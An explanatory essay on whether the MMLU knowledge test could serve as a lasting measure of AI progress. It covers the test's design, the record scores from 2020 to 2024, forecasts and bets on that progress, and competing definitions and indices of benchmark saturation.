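# Can accuracy on a knowledge test be a lasting measure of AI progress?

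## What did the makers of the MMLU test claim, and on what grounds?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Seven researchers, four of them at UC Berkeley, released it on 7 September 2020, and it became one of the most widely used tests of its kind. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) predicted in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that the test would probably last and that its scores would be meaningful.

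A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU is a knowledge test, meaning a benchmark whose questions have known answers and come from subjects that people study. Its score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A goalpost is a score that a field agrees to aim for and treat as a sign of progress.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

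By 2020 the field had nearly exhausted two benchmarks in quick succession. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing tasks on English sentences, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into a single score. The best model scored 70.0 at launch. A year later Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, set out to estimate the remaining headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest score anyone could reach. They paid crowd workers to do the same tasks and got a human score of 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 when they wrote, in late May 2019, and 88.4 by early July.

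The GLUE team already had a replacement, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They asked other researchers for harder tasks, received about 30 proposals, and rejected those that BERT, a strong model of the day, could already do or that people could not do without long training. The final set had eight tasks, two of them kept from GLUE. People scored 89.8 and the best baseline model 71.5, and the team wrote that they believed the gaps "will be challenging to close". Five months later, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported 88.9 for a model named T5. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single model first passed the human score on 29 December 2020, by a tenth of a point. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, soon suggested that SuperGLUE might need replacing too.

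(Hendrycks and colleagues rounded both spans to about a year. Counting from each paper to the day a model passed the human score gives up to fifteen months for GLUE and about twenty for SuperGLUE, though on SuperGLUE a model came within a point after five.)

The human scores are somewhat suspect. Nangia and Bowman's workers saw 20 practice examples per task, while the models trained on as many as 393,000. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that some of the human scores for SuperGLUE rest on 100 sampled items and a majority vote of five crowd workers. So a model that beat the human score had done better than briefly instructed non-experts on tasks it had been trained on extensively.

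Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, described systems that topped the leaderboards but failed on simple examples of the skills being tested. Bowman had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Hendrycks and colleagues had already concluded that existing tests missed important parts of language understanding, and they suggested that knowledge was one of them. SuperGLUE excluded tasks that required specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes or scientific papers; every task had to be within reach of most college-educated English speakers. Yet models were by then training on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites, and hardly anyone was testing what they had learned from them.

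### How the authors built MMLU

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They also took questions from undergraduate courses and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Each question has four options. Some subjects are tested at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, and Professional Psychology draws on practice material for the licensing exam for psychologists.

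A question from College Biology is fairly typical of the middle of the range. In a population in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium (the textbook model in which people pair at random and allele frequencies stay constant), 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele. What proportion of people carry the allele but are not at risk of the disease? The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400.

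The last option, 38/400, is correct. If the allele has frequency q, people with two copies make up q² of the population, so q² = 1/400 and q = 1/20. Carriers have one copy, which can come from either parent, so their share is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. The wrong options are answers a student could reach by mistake: 1/400 is the share of people who fall ill, 20/400 is q itself, and 19/400 leaves out the factor of two. A model has to know the rule and apply it, and MMLU's makers wanted to test both.

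They also changed how models prepare for the test. GLUE came with training sets, but MMLU has no large one. From a large enough training set, a model can learn the habits of the people who labelled the data as well as the skill itself. MMLU has five worked examples per subject, 1,540 questions for adjusting a model's settings, and 14,079 test questions, with at least 100 in every subject. (These come to 15,904, four short of the total the paper gives.) MMLU's makers assumed that a model had already learned what it needed in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, much as a person learns law more from books and lectures than from old exam papers.

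The test's makers gave the exam to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Each prompt contained a line naming the subject, up to five questions with their answers, and then the new question. They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

The questions came from free websites, and the same pages may be in a model's training data. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reports a check for this. If GPT-3 had memorised questions, it should have found their wording unusually predictable and also answered them correctly. Instead, across the 57 subjects, accuracy tended to be lower where the wording was more predictable, with a correlation of −0.43 when the prompt held no worked examples and −0.56 when it did. The paper adds that most of its sources keep questions and answers on separate pages. This is decent evidence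 about GPT-3 but not about later models, whose developers could download the whole test.

### An enduring and informative goalpost

The prediction comes in section 3 of the paper, at the end of the description of the test: "These properties make the test likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost." The properties in question are the ones that a successful model would need. Spelled out, and with one step filled in from the results, the argument runs:

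1. The test covers 57 subjects, at levels up to the professional.
2. To do well on it, a model must therefore be well-rounded, know a great deal about the world and solve problems at the level of an expert.
3. The models of 2020 were far from this.
4. So the test will take a long time to master, and a high score will show that a model has these abilities.

The conclusion makes two claims, that the test is enduring and that it is informative. A test is enduring if models still have room to improve on it, and informative if its scores measure something about their ability. A test can be one without the other. An exam that asked models to predict coin tosses would always leave room to improve, but its scores would not measure ability.

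GLUE had a mild case of this. One of its nine tasks, WNLI, was a set of pronoun puzzles, and as of May 2019 no system had done better on it than always giving the more common answer. Nangia and Bowman saw this as a real weakness in the models, and to some extent it was. But Wang and colleagues explained in the SuperGLUE paper that sentences from the training set reappeared in the development set with the correct answer reversed, so a model that memorised its training examples could score far below chance. Part of the remaining room for improvement on WNLI was therefore unrelated to understanding pronouns.

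GLUE as a whole failed in the opposite way, by running out of headroom. While scores could still rise, they followed the advances that people in the field cared about, from 66.5 for a system built on ELMo to 72.8 for the first GPT and 80.2 for BERT. Even then, it was unclear exactly what the score measured. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE became a general marker of progress in language technology, on the suggestion that success at its particular tasks was at least progress towards full language understanding. MMLU's makers drew a similar inference, from results in 57 subjects to a model's knowledge and problem solving in general.

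Bowman and Dahl also treat the two matters separately in their list of what a good benchmark needs. One item is validity, meaning that if one system clearly outscores another, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. Another is statistical power, the ability to detect differences between models, which is harder to achieve as scores approach 100%. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes a twentieth of the remaining errors, just as going from 80% to 81% does, but detecting the smaller step takes about a hundred times as many questions.

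In the MMLU argument both claims hang on step 2, and they ask different things of it. For the score to be informative, step 2 has to be true, which means that there is no way to a high mark that goes round the abilities. For the test to endure, the abilities must also be slow in coming, and nothing in the four steps is about speed. If somebody found a quick way to build well-rounded, knowledgeable models, MMLU would be informative and short-lived. (The argument also leaves out a plainer limit: mistakes in the answer key, of which MMLU has some, cap the score that even a perfect model can get.)

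SuperGLUE's makers had recently expected that significant progress on their test would require "substantive innovations" in several core areas of machine learning, but T5 came within a point of the human score that same year. Unlike SuperGLUE, MMLU tested specialist knowledge, so the case that it would last longer rested mostly on how hard that knowledge would be for models.

### The first results

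Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also tested some smaller models and UnifiedQA, which other researchers had built on T5 and trained on existing question-answering datasets.

| Test taker | Accuracy (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 26.0 | 1.3 |
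| GPT-2, with extra training on questions | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| Crowd workers | 34.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9 | 25.2 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8 | 86.4 |

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, but no experts took the test to produce that figure. The researchers looked up how well test takers at the 95th percentile do on the real exams behind the questions, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such information, they made what they called an educated guess. They then averaged the results, though the method hardly supports a estimate precise to one decimal place. The figure represents the combined knowledge of many specialists, since no single person is in the top 5% in all 57 subjects.

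When MMLU came out, GPT-3 scored more than nine points higher on it than crowd workers did. GLUE and SuperGLUE had used similar workers as the human standard, so by that standard GPT-3 was already superhuman. MMLU had room for improvement because it compared models with experts instead.

The right-hand column needs some explaining. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, so the raw figures flatter everyone. Frary (2025), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the usual remedy, which was already old when the module first appeared in 1988:

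FS = R − W/(C − 1)

Here R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. Someone who guesses blindly among four options will get about one right for every three wrong, so the formula takes off a point for every three wrong answers. A model that answers all N questions has W = N − R, which gives FS = (4R − N)/3. Dividing by N, and writing the score as a percentage, turns this into

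corrected share = (score − 25)/75

For GPT-3 that is 18.9/75, or 0.252. It had come about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

This doesn't mean that GPT-3 knew a quarter of the answers. The formula assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options, and Frary considers the name "correction for guessing" badly misleading for that reason. Someone who rules out one wrong option on each of 15 questions and then guesses can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, and the formula gives them 1⅔ points even though they knew none of the answers. False beliefs lower the score. Asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 put 97.5% confidence on 23, which is the number of pairs, and the formula deducts points for this error as if it were a guess. The correction does give the scale a sensible zero, and it doesn't change the ranking of the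 models.

Two days after the test's release, the AI news site Synced published *New Multitask Benchmark Suggests Even the Best Language Models Don't Have a Clue* (2020), which took the low scores to mean that the models understood little of what they had read. So people were treating the score as informative from the start. If a later model gets 90%, anyone who read 43.9% that way would need a reason to stop believing that the test measures understanding.

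### Why the authors expected slow progress

Scores in 2020 varied widely by subject. GPT-3 ranged from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry, and UnifiedQA reached 82.5% in marketing, but neither matched experts in any subject. In a subject with only 100 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about four points, so 26% is no different from guessing. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical ones that require calculation. It did better at College Medicine (47.4%) than at Elementary Mathematics (29.9%). It could state the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations but still completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Scores were also close to chance on Professional Law and on a set of questions about everyday moral judgements. Because the overall score averages all subjects, a model cannot get near the top on its strong subjects alone, so this pattern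 suggested that many separate weaknesses would need fixing.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, describes an attempt to raise a model's score on Professional Law. The model, RoBERTa-base, scored 32.8% after training on about 2,000 extra law questions. It scored 36.1% when it was first trained on some 1.6 million summaries of legal cases and then on the same questions. The paper concludes that more good text on a subject helps but may not help enough. This was a weak basis for a forecast, because RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3, and its results are little guide to what a large model would learn from the same text.

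The test's makers also worried that there might not be enough text. Research on scaling at the time suggested that a model ten times larger needs about five times as much data. A successor to GPT-3 with nearly two trillion parameters would have been very expensive and would have needed five times the text, but people write far less about esoteric branches of knowledge than about everyday situations. Practice questions could not fill the gap, since the makers counted fewer than 5,000 for the American bar exam. They called it "unclear" whether simply scaling up existing models would solve the test.

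The results also contained evidence on the other side. GPT-3's three smaller versions, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The next size up, about thirteen times larger, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA then beat that with a sixteenth of the parameters because it had been trained on other question sets, so increasing size was not the only way to raise scores. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both facts, and remarked that meaningful progress on the test had become possible only in recent months. One jump is weak evidence for a trend, but the law experiment was no stronger, and the jump turned out to be the better guide to how fast scores would rise.

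## How fast did MMLU scores rise, and who foresaw it?

The record score on MMLU rose from 48.9% in September 2020 to 90.0% in December 2023, just above the 89.8% that the test's makers had estimated experts would score.

### The record scores

Most of the figures below come from the developers' own papers. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) and Gopher's successor, Chinchilla, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-4 and the previous record holder, Google's Flan-PaLM. Google reported Gemini Ultra's score in *Gemini* (2023). The score for o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, comes from *The Memo*, a newsletter sent out within hours of the model's release (Thompson, 2024).

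| Date | Model | Score (%) | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9 | At once, after up to five worked examples |
| September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9 | At once, after training on other question sets |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0 | At once, after five worked examples |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6 | At once, after five worked examples |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2 | After extra training on tasks phrased as instructions |
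| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4 | At once, after five worked examples |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0 | By a vote among up to 32 written-out attempts |
| September 2024 | o1 | 92.3 | After reasoning at length |

Google changed the procedure for the score in the Gemini row. The model wrote out its reasoning (called a chain of thought) up to 32 separate times for each question. If enough of the attempts agreed, Google counted their shared answer. Otherwise, it used the single answer the model gave without writing out its reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions.

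The models' ranking depended on this procedure. With it, Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% and GPT-4 87.29%. In the test's 2020 form, with five worked examples and an immediate answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%, so GPT-4 was ahead and neither model reached expert level. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside comparison from the same month, left the voting out because it "significantly increases cost". Gemini Ultra's 90.04% exceeded the expert estimate by only about 34 questions out of 14,079, which is roughly what chance variation would produce, and part of that estimate was a guess. The 92.3% for o1 exceeds the estimate by a larger margin, 2.5 points.

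By then developers had stopped leading with MMLU. OpenAI had put GPT-4's result in the introduction to its report and in the first row of its benchmark table, and Google had put Gemini Ultra's score in the first row of its own table. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 in September 2024, mentioned MMLU in only one sentence, in a passage on "several other ML benchmarks", which said that o1 had beaten GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects. So the change came between December 2023 and September 2024, although Thompson's newsletter still listed the MMLU record first on the day o1 was announced.

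MMLU stayed in use in translation. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on machine-translated questions, and in 24 of 26 languages it beat the best score any earlier model had reached in English. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, a safety report from December 2024, used a more careful version that OpenAI had paid professional translators to produce in 14 languages. The translated test serves a narrower purpose, measuring how much of a model's knowledge carries over to other languages.

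### What drove the gains

MMLU's makers had doubted that scaling up alone would be enough, partly because they expected specialist text to run short, but it didn't in the next two years. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), only 12.8% of the roughly 2.3 trillion DeepMind had collected. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and trained on four times as much text. It scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* concludes that most large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

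Scale is the usual explanation for the rise in MMLU scores, and it is mostly right, but it explains less of the early rise. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. GPT-3 and Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by this measure Gopher took about 1.6 times as much computing as GPT-3, and Chinchilla took no more than Gopher. Yet Chinchilla scored nearly 24 points higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with at most about 60% more computing. Some of that gain must have come from better text and a better balance between text and model size. Model size did matter, since Gopher did much better than its own smaller versions in most academic subjects even though they all trained on the same text.

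Mathematics was the exception. On MMLU's High School Mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model from the same family. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including College Mathematics and Formal Logic. *Scaling Language Models* says scale alone is unlikely to produce a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same weakness in GPT-3 and gave it as one reason to expect slow progress. They were right about mathematics up to 2022, but the average could rise a long way without it. Chinchilla already scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law.

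Extra training after the main run also raised scores. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) describes Flan-PaLM, which Google made by training its model PaLM further on 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM scored 9.4 points higher than PaLM on average across a group of benchmarks that included MMLU.

GPT-4 then added eleven points in one step. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of MMLU's seven authors, attributed most of the gain to scale, because GPT-4 had set the record with the plain five-example prompt and no tuning for the test. One of OpenAI's results fits this view. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after the later training in which people rate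 its answers. It had learned what it needed for such questions in pretraining, much as MMLU's makers had assumed a model would.

### What forecasters expected

Steinhardt also ran the most direct test of the word "enduring". In August 2021, eleven months after MMLU came out, his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability for every range of scores, which later showed how likely they had thought the actual results were.

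On average, the 73 forecasters expected MMLU scores of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, a rise of about six points a year. They did not say when models would reach expert level, but in effect they agreed with MMLU's makers, because at that pace models would have reached it in the second half of 2027, about seven years after the test's release.

Gopher passed the 2022 forecast in December 2021, just over two months after the contest closed. Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast in March 2022, fifteen months early. The record at the first deadline was about 68%, a result the forecasters had rated "incredibly unlikely", according to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper in *Language models surprised us* (2023).

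Hypermind's software accounts for some of the error because it capped how widely a forecaster could spread the probabilities. One participant thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, the result would have fallen inside his 90% range. But the cap doesn't explain why the central estimate was eleven points too low. The forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on another test, which measured how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures. Their biggest miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems whose development Hendrycks had also led, where they expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. Cotra and Piper point out that Steinhardt had found even the forecasters' predictions for MATH surprisingly high. So Steinhardt, who had co-written MMLU and hired the forecasters, was as unprepared for the speed of progress as they were.

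Steinhardt did better the next year. On 17 July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile, meaning he had given a score at least that high about a one-in-three chance. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed again, by a wider margin. Their median forecast in July was 72.5%, and Steinhardt said then that this looked too low, since combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. They could revise their forecasts until mid-August, and his reasoning was public, but GPT-4's score still fell far outside the range they thought plausible.

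Steinhardt correctly reasoned that gains would come from general improvements in language models and that most of these would come from scaling. He somewhat underestimated the effect of scaling because he calculated what a larger model would gain from the same amount of text, but larger models are usually trained on more text as well.

A third group of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI and other fields, others "superforecasters" with a long record of accurate predictions, and had them argue with each other about risks to humanity. Among the 172 questions were several about benchmarks. The institute checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).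 In its summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 | 2.3 |

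The experts gave the MMLU result a 25% chance, so we can't say they got it badly wrong. The superforecasters gave it a one-in-fourteen chance. They had also thought three other results unlikely, and all four forecasts erred in the same direction, though the four are hardly independent, since one strong model can raise several scores at once. But across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

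The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants in both groups failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend. Such a rule would have done very well on MMLU. A straight line from UnifiedQA's 48.9% in September 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.6% in March 2022 rises by about one point a month. Extending it gives 83% for June 2023 and 89% for December 2023, when the best scores were 86.4% and 90.0%. Two scores are too few to establish a trend reliably, and the line had to fail eventually because it passes 100% in the autumn of 2024. But nobody needed inside knowledge to draw it, and it came much closer than Hypermind's paid forecasters did.

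Later forecasts of other benchmarks have been better. For a survey about 2025, 421 people predicted scores on five tests related to the automation of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers and found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, about seven points too high on one, and roughly 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. Most respondents had volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to repeat the mistake of 2021.

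### A bet on every subject

In April 2022, weeks after Chinchilla's result, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) offered a bet based partly on MMLU in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can do.) They were responding to another writer's claim that AI might well become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, which they thought was strongly overstated. They listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour.

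The first event in the bet was a score above 80% on all tasks in MMLU. The others included 90% on MATH, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, and a robot that could wash and put away dishes at about human speed. Two people took the bet. One staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and the other $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

The bet's MMLU condition was much harder to meet than it sounds, because a model had to pass in all 57 subjects. The usual score is an average, so a strong subject makes up for a weak one. Under the bet, a model with 95% in 56 subjects and 79% in the last would fail, despite averaging 94.7%.

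Luck also changes the lowest subject score a lot, though it hardly changes the average over 14,000 questions. If a model can answer 85% of the questions of the kind asked in a subject, and the test includes 100 of them, then about one time in ten it will get 80 or fewer right purely because of which questions came up. With ten such subjects, the chance of that happening in at least one is about two in three. On the other hand, the lowest score is closer to what "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" had in mind when it said that a successful model would have to be well-rounded.

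Barnett's confidence did not last long. After the jump on MATH that summer he looked through the problems himself, found many of them routine, and put his chance of winning the 2026 bet at 50%. By November he expected to lose. In a retrospective he went through the list and found fault with nearly every item. On MMLU he had missed that the trend pointed to 90% within a few years. He had also put the score for pure guessing at 20% instead of 25%, and he now thought that 80% "would not even indicate high competency". (Corrected for guessing, 80% comes to 73%.)

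On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett conceded and paid. He did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it scored above 80% in every subject. He conceded because he expected to lose, and because a win would probably have rested on a technicality. Besiroglu followed on 23 December, less than three weeks after Google announced Gemini. The bet ended without anyone establishing whether a model had met the MMLU condition.

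Barnett and Besiroglu had picked benchmarks because people who disagreed about almost everything else could accept them as neutral markers. Those people agreed much less on what passing a benchmark would mean. Over two years, Barnett moved his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for an AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected more than twenty years between the two.

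### How long the headroom lasted

Models first scored above the human standard on GLUE within fifteen months of its publication, on SuperGLUE after about twenty months and on MMLU after thirty-nine. MMLU's useful life was somewhat shorter, since the record score rose by 37.5 points in the first thirty months, up to GPT-4, but by only 5.9 in the next eighteen, up to o1. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, had plenty of room to improve on MMLU for an estimated two and a half to three years. That is about twice as long as GLUE lasted, and less than half as long as the 2021 forecasts implied.

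Models took longer to reach the human score on MMLU than on GLUE or SuperGLUE because they started further below it. At launch, the best model was 17 points below the human score on GLUE, 18 on SuperGLUE and 41 on MMLU. The gap closed by an average of 1.1 points a month on GLUE, 0.9 on SuperGLUE and 1.05 on MMLU. A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, so the close match is partly luck. Still, these rates show no sign that specialist knowledge slowed the models down.

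## When is a benchmark saturated, and how long does that take?

The estimate that MMLU was useful for two and a half to three years depends on what counts as the end of its usefulness. Researchers usually say a benchmark stops being useful when it is saturated, but they use the word in several ways, which give dates for MMLU that are years apart.

### What saturation means

Human performance is a common standard for saturation. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plots popular benchmarks on one graph, setting each one's first score to −1 and its human score to 0, so a line reaches zero when models match people. On MMLU, the date depends on which people set the standard, because models had already reached the crowd workers' score when the test came out but did not reach the experts' score until December 2023. Progress can also continue past the human score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic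 Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, where a model can keep improving long after it beats the best human attempt.

Another standard is the ceiling, the highest score that a model with perfect knowledge could get, given the errors in the answer key. This is the most literal meaning of saturation, since a model at the ceiling has nothing left to gain. The ceiling is rarely known, because experts have to recheck the questions to find it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that nobody has done this for the vast majority of benchmarks.

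*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) starts from discriminative power, a benchmark's ability to distinguish between models by more than chance variation. MMLU could still separate the two best models in December 2023, the month when a model first reached expert level. In the test's original form, GPT-4 scored 2.7 points higher than Gemini Ultra, a difference of about 380 questions, which is far too large to be due to chance.

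Some researchers pick a threshold. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. By that rule SNIPS, which asks a model to sort smart-home commands into seven types, is saturated, because 32 of 41 models scored above 80%. The rule ignores differences between high scores, and its result depends on which models are tested. But it did flag a benchmark on which a high score is little evidence of a model's ability, even at sorting commands in other tests. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very badly on the other tests in the comparison.

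Single questions can also be saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models of a given half-year all get it right on the first attempt. The paper found that having a judge compare two correct answers to such a question still helped predict how capable the models were, although it helped less when the definition required more models to have solved the question. Saturation therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, since questions that every model answers correctly may still separate the models by the quality of their work.

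### Stagnation

The best models can have similar scores that are still well below the highest achievable score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. They call a benchmark saturated only when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can reach. The distinction matters when deciding whether to retire a test, because a better model may make a stagnated benchmark useful again.

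One of their examples is LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions so that models cannot learn them in advance. Even so, the top five models were within 1.09 points of each other, at around 79%. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) also discuss the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, in conference slides from June 2026 that are also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They say models were stuck on it until there was a breakthrough in how developers built models.

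While a benchmark's record score is flat, it is hard to tell whether the benchmark is saturated or progress has only stalled. Ott and colleagues list three reasons why record scores may stop rising: the technology is not good enough, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. They sorted 1,079 histories of record scores, from 654 benchmarks, by shape. In 460 the record rose fairly steadily, and in 378 it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved. In the other 241, more than a fifth of the total, it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Someone looking at one of these during the plateau could easily have concluded that the benchmark was saturated.

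Loss of interest may also have slowed the rise in MMLU's record score, since a record rises slowly when few people try to beat it, regardless of the highest achievable score.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the error in that gap. Suppose that the best model scores 92% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. (These scores are invented.) The calculation has four steps:

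1. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n^0.5. For MMLU this is √14,079, or about 119.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far luck alone would typically move it: √[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10)/119] = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.
3. Divide the gap by this error to get R: 0.02/0.037 = 0.54.
4. Calculate exp(−R²). Here it is exp(−0.29), or 0.75.

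An index of 1 would mean that the first and fifth models had the same score. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9, so the imaginary MMLU leaderboard has high saturation.

This result depends on the first step. A gap of two points on MMLU is about 280 questions. If we keep all 14,079 questions in the formula, the standard error falls to 0.34 points, R rises to 5.9, and the index is about 10⁻¹⁵. By this measure, the same five scores would show that MMLU is almost completely unsaturated.

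The paper explains the square root only by saying that the index would otherwise depend too strongly on test size. A better reason to distrust the ordinary error is that it covers only the luck of which questions came up. Leaderboards also mix results that developers obtained in different ways, which can matter as much as it did for Gemini Ultra. But the error from these differences is about as large on a long test as on a short one, while the square root penalises long tests the most. The square root cuts MMLU to less than a hundredth of its size and a 500-question test only to about a twentieth. It also leaves out a correction that would reduce the error, because models on a leaderboard answer the same questions and much of their shared luck cancels out when we compare them.

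The paper gives enough detail on five benchmarks to repeat the calculation with all their questions, which means raising the published index to the power √n. The last column shows this recalculation, which is not in the paper.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, n^0.5 | Index, all n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
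| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| MMLU, invented scores | 14,079 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The five real benchmarks stay in the same order, but their labels change. MATH-500 goes from very high saturation to low, even though its top models score between 98.2% and 99.2% and have little room to improve. The published version's label for MATH-500 is more sensible. But that version counts an 11.4-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam as only 1.2 standard errors, when a lead of 285 questions out of 2,500 is plainly not luck.

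The paper also has a pass-or-fail rule that counts the top models as statistically alike if R is below 1.96. All five benchmarks in the table meet this rule, including Humanity's Last Exam, which the index puts in the "low" group. A benchmark can meet the rule with an index as low as 0.02. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark on which AI agents reproduce published research, uses the pass-or-fail rule. Two papers can therefore cite the same method and reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

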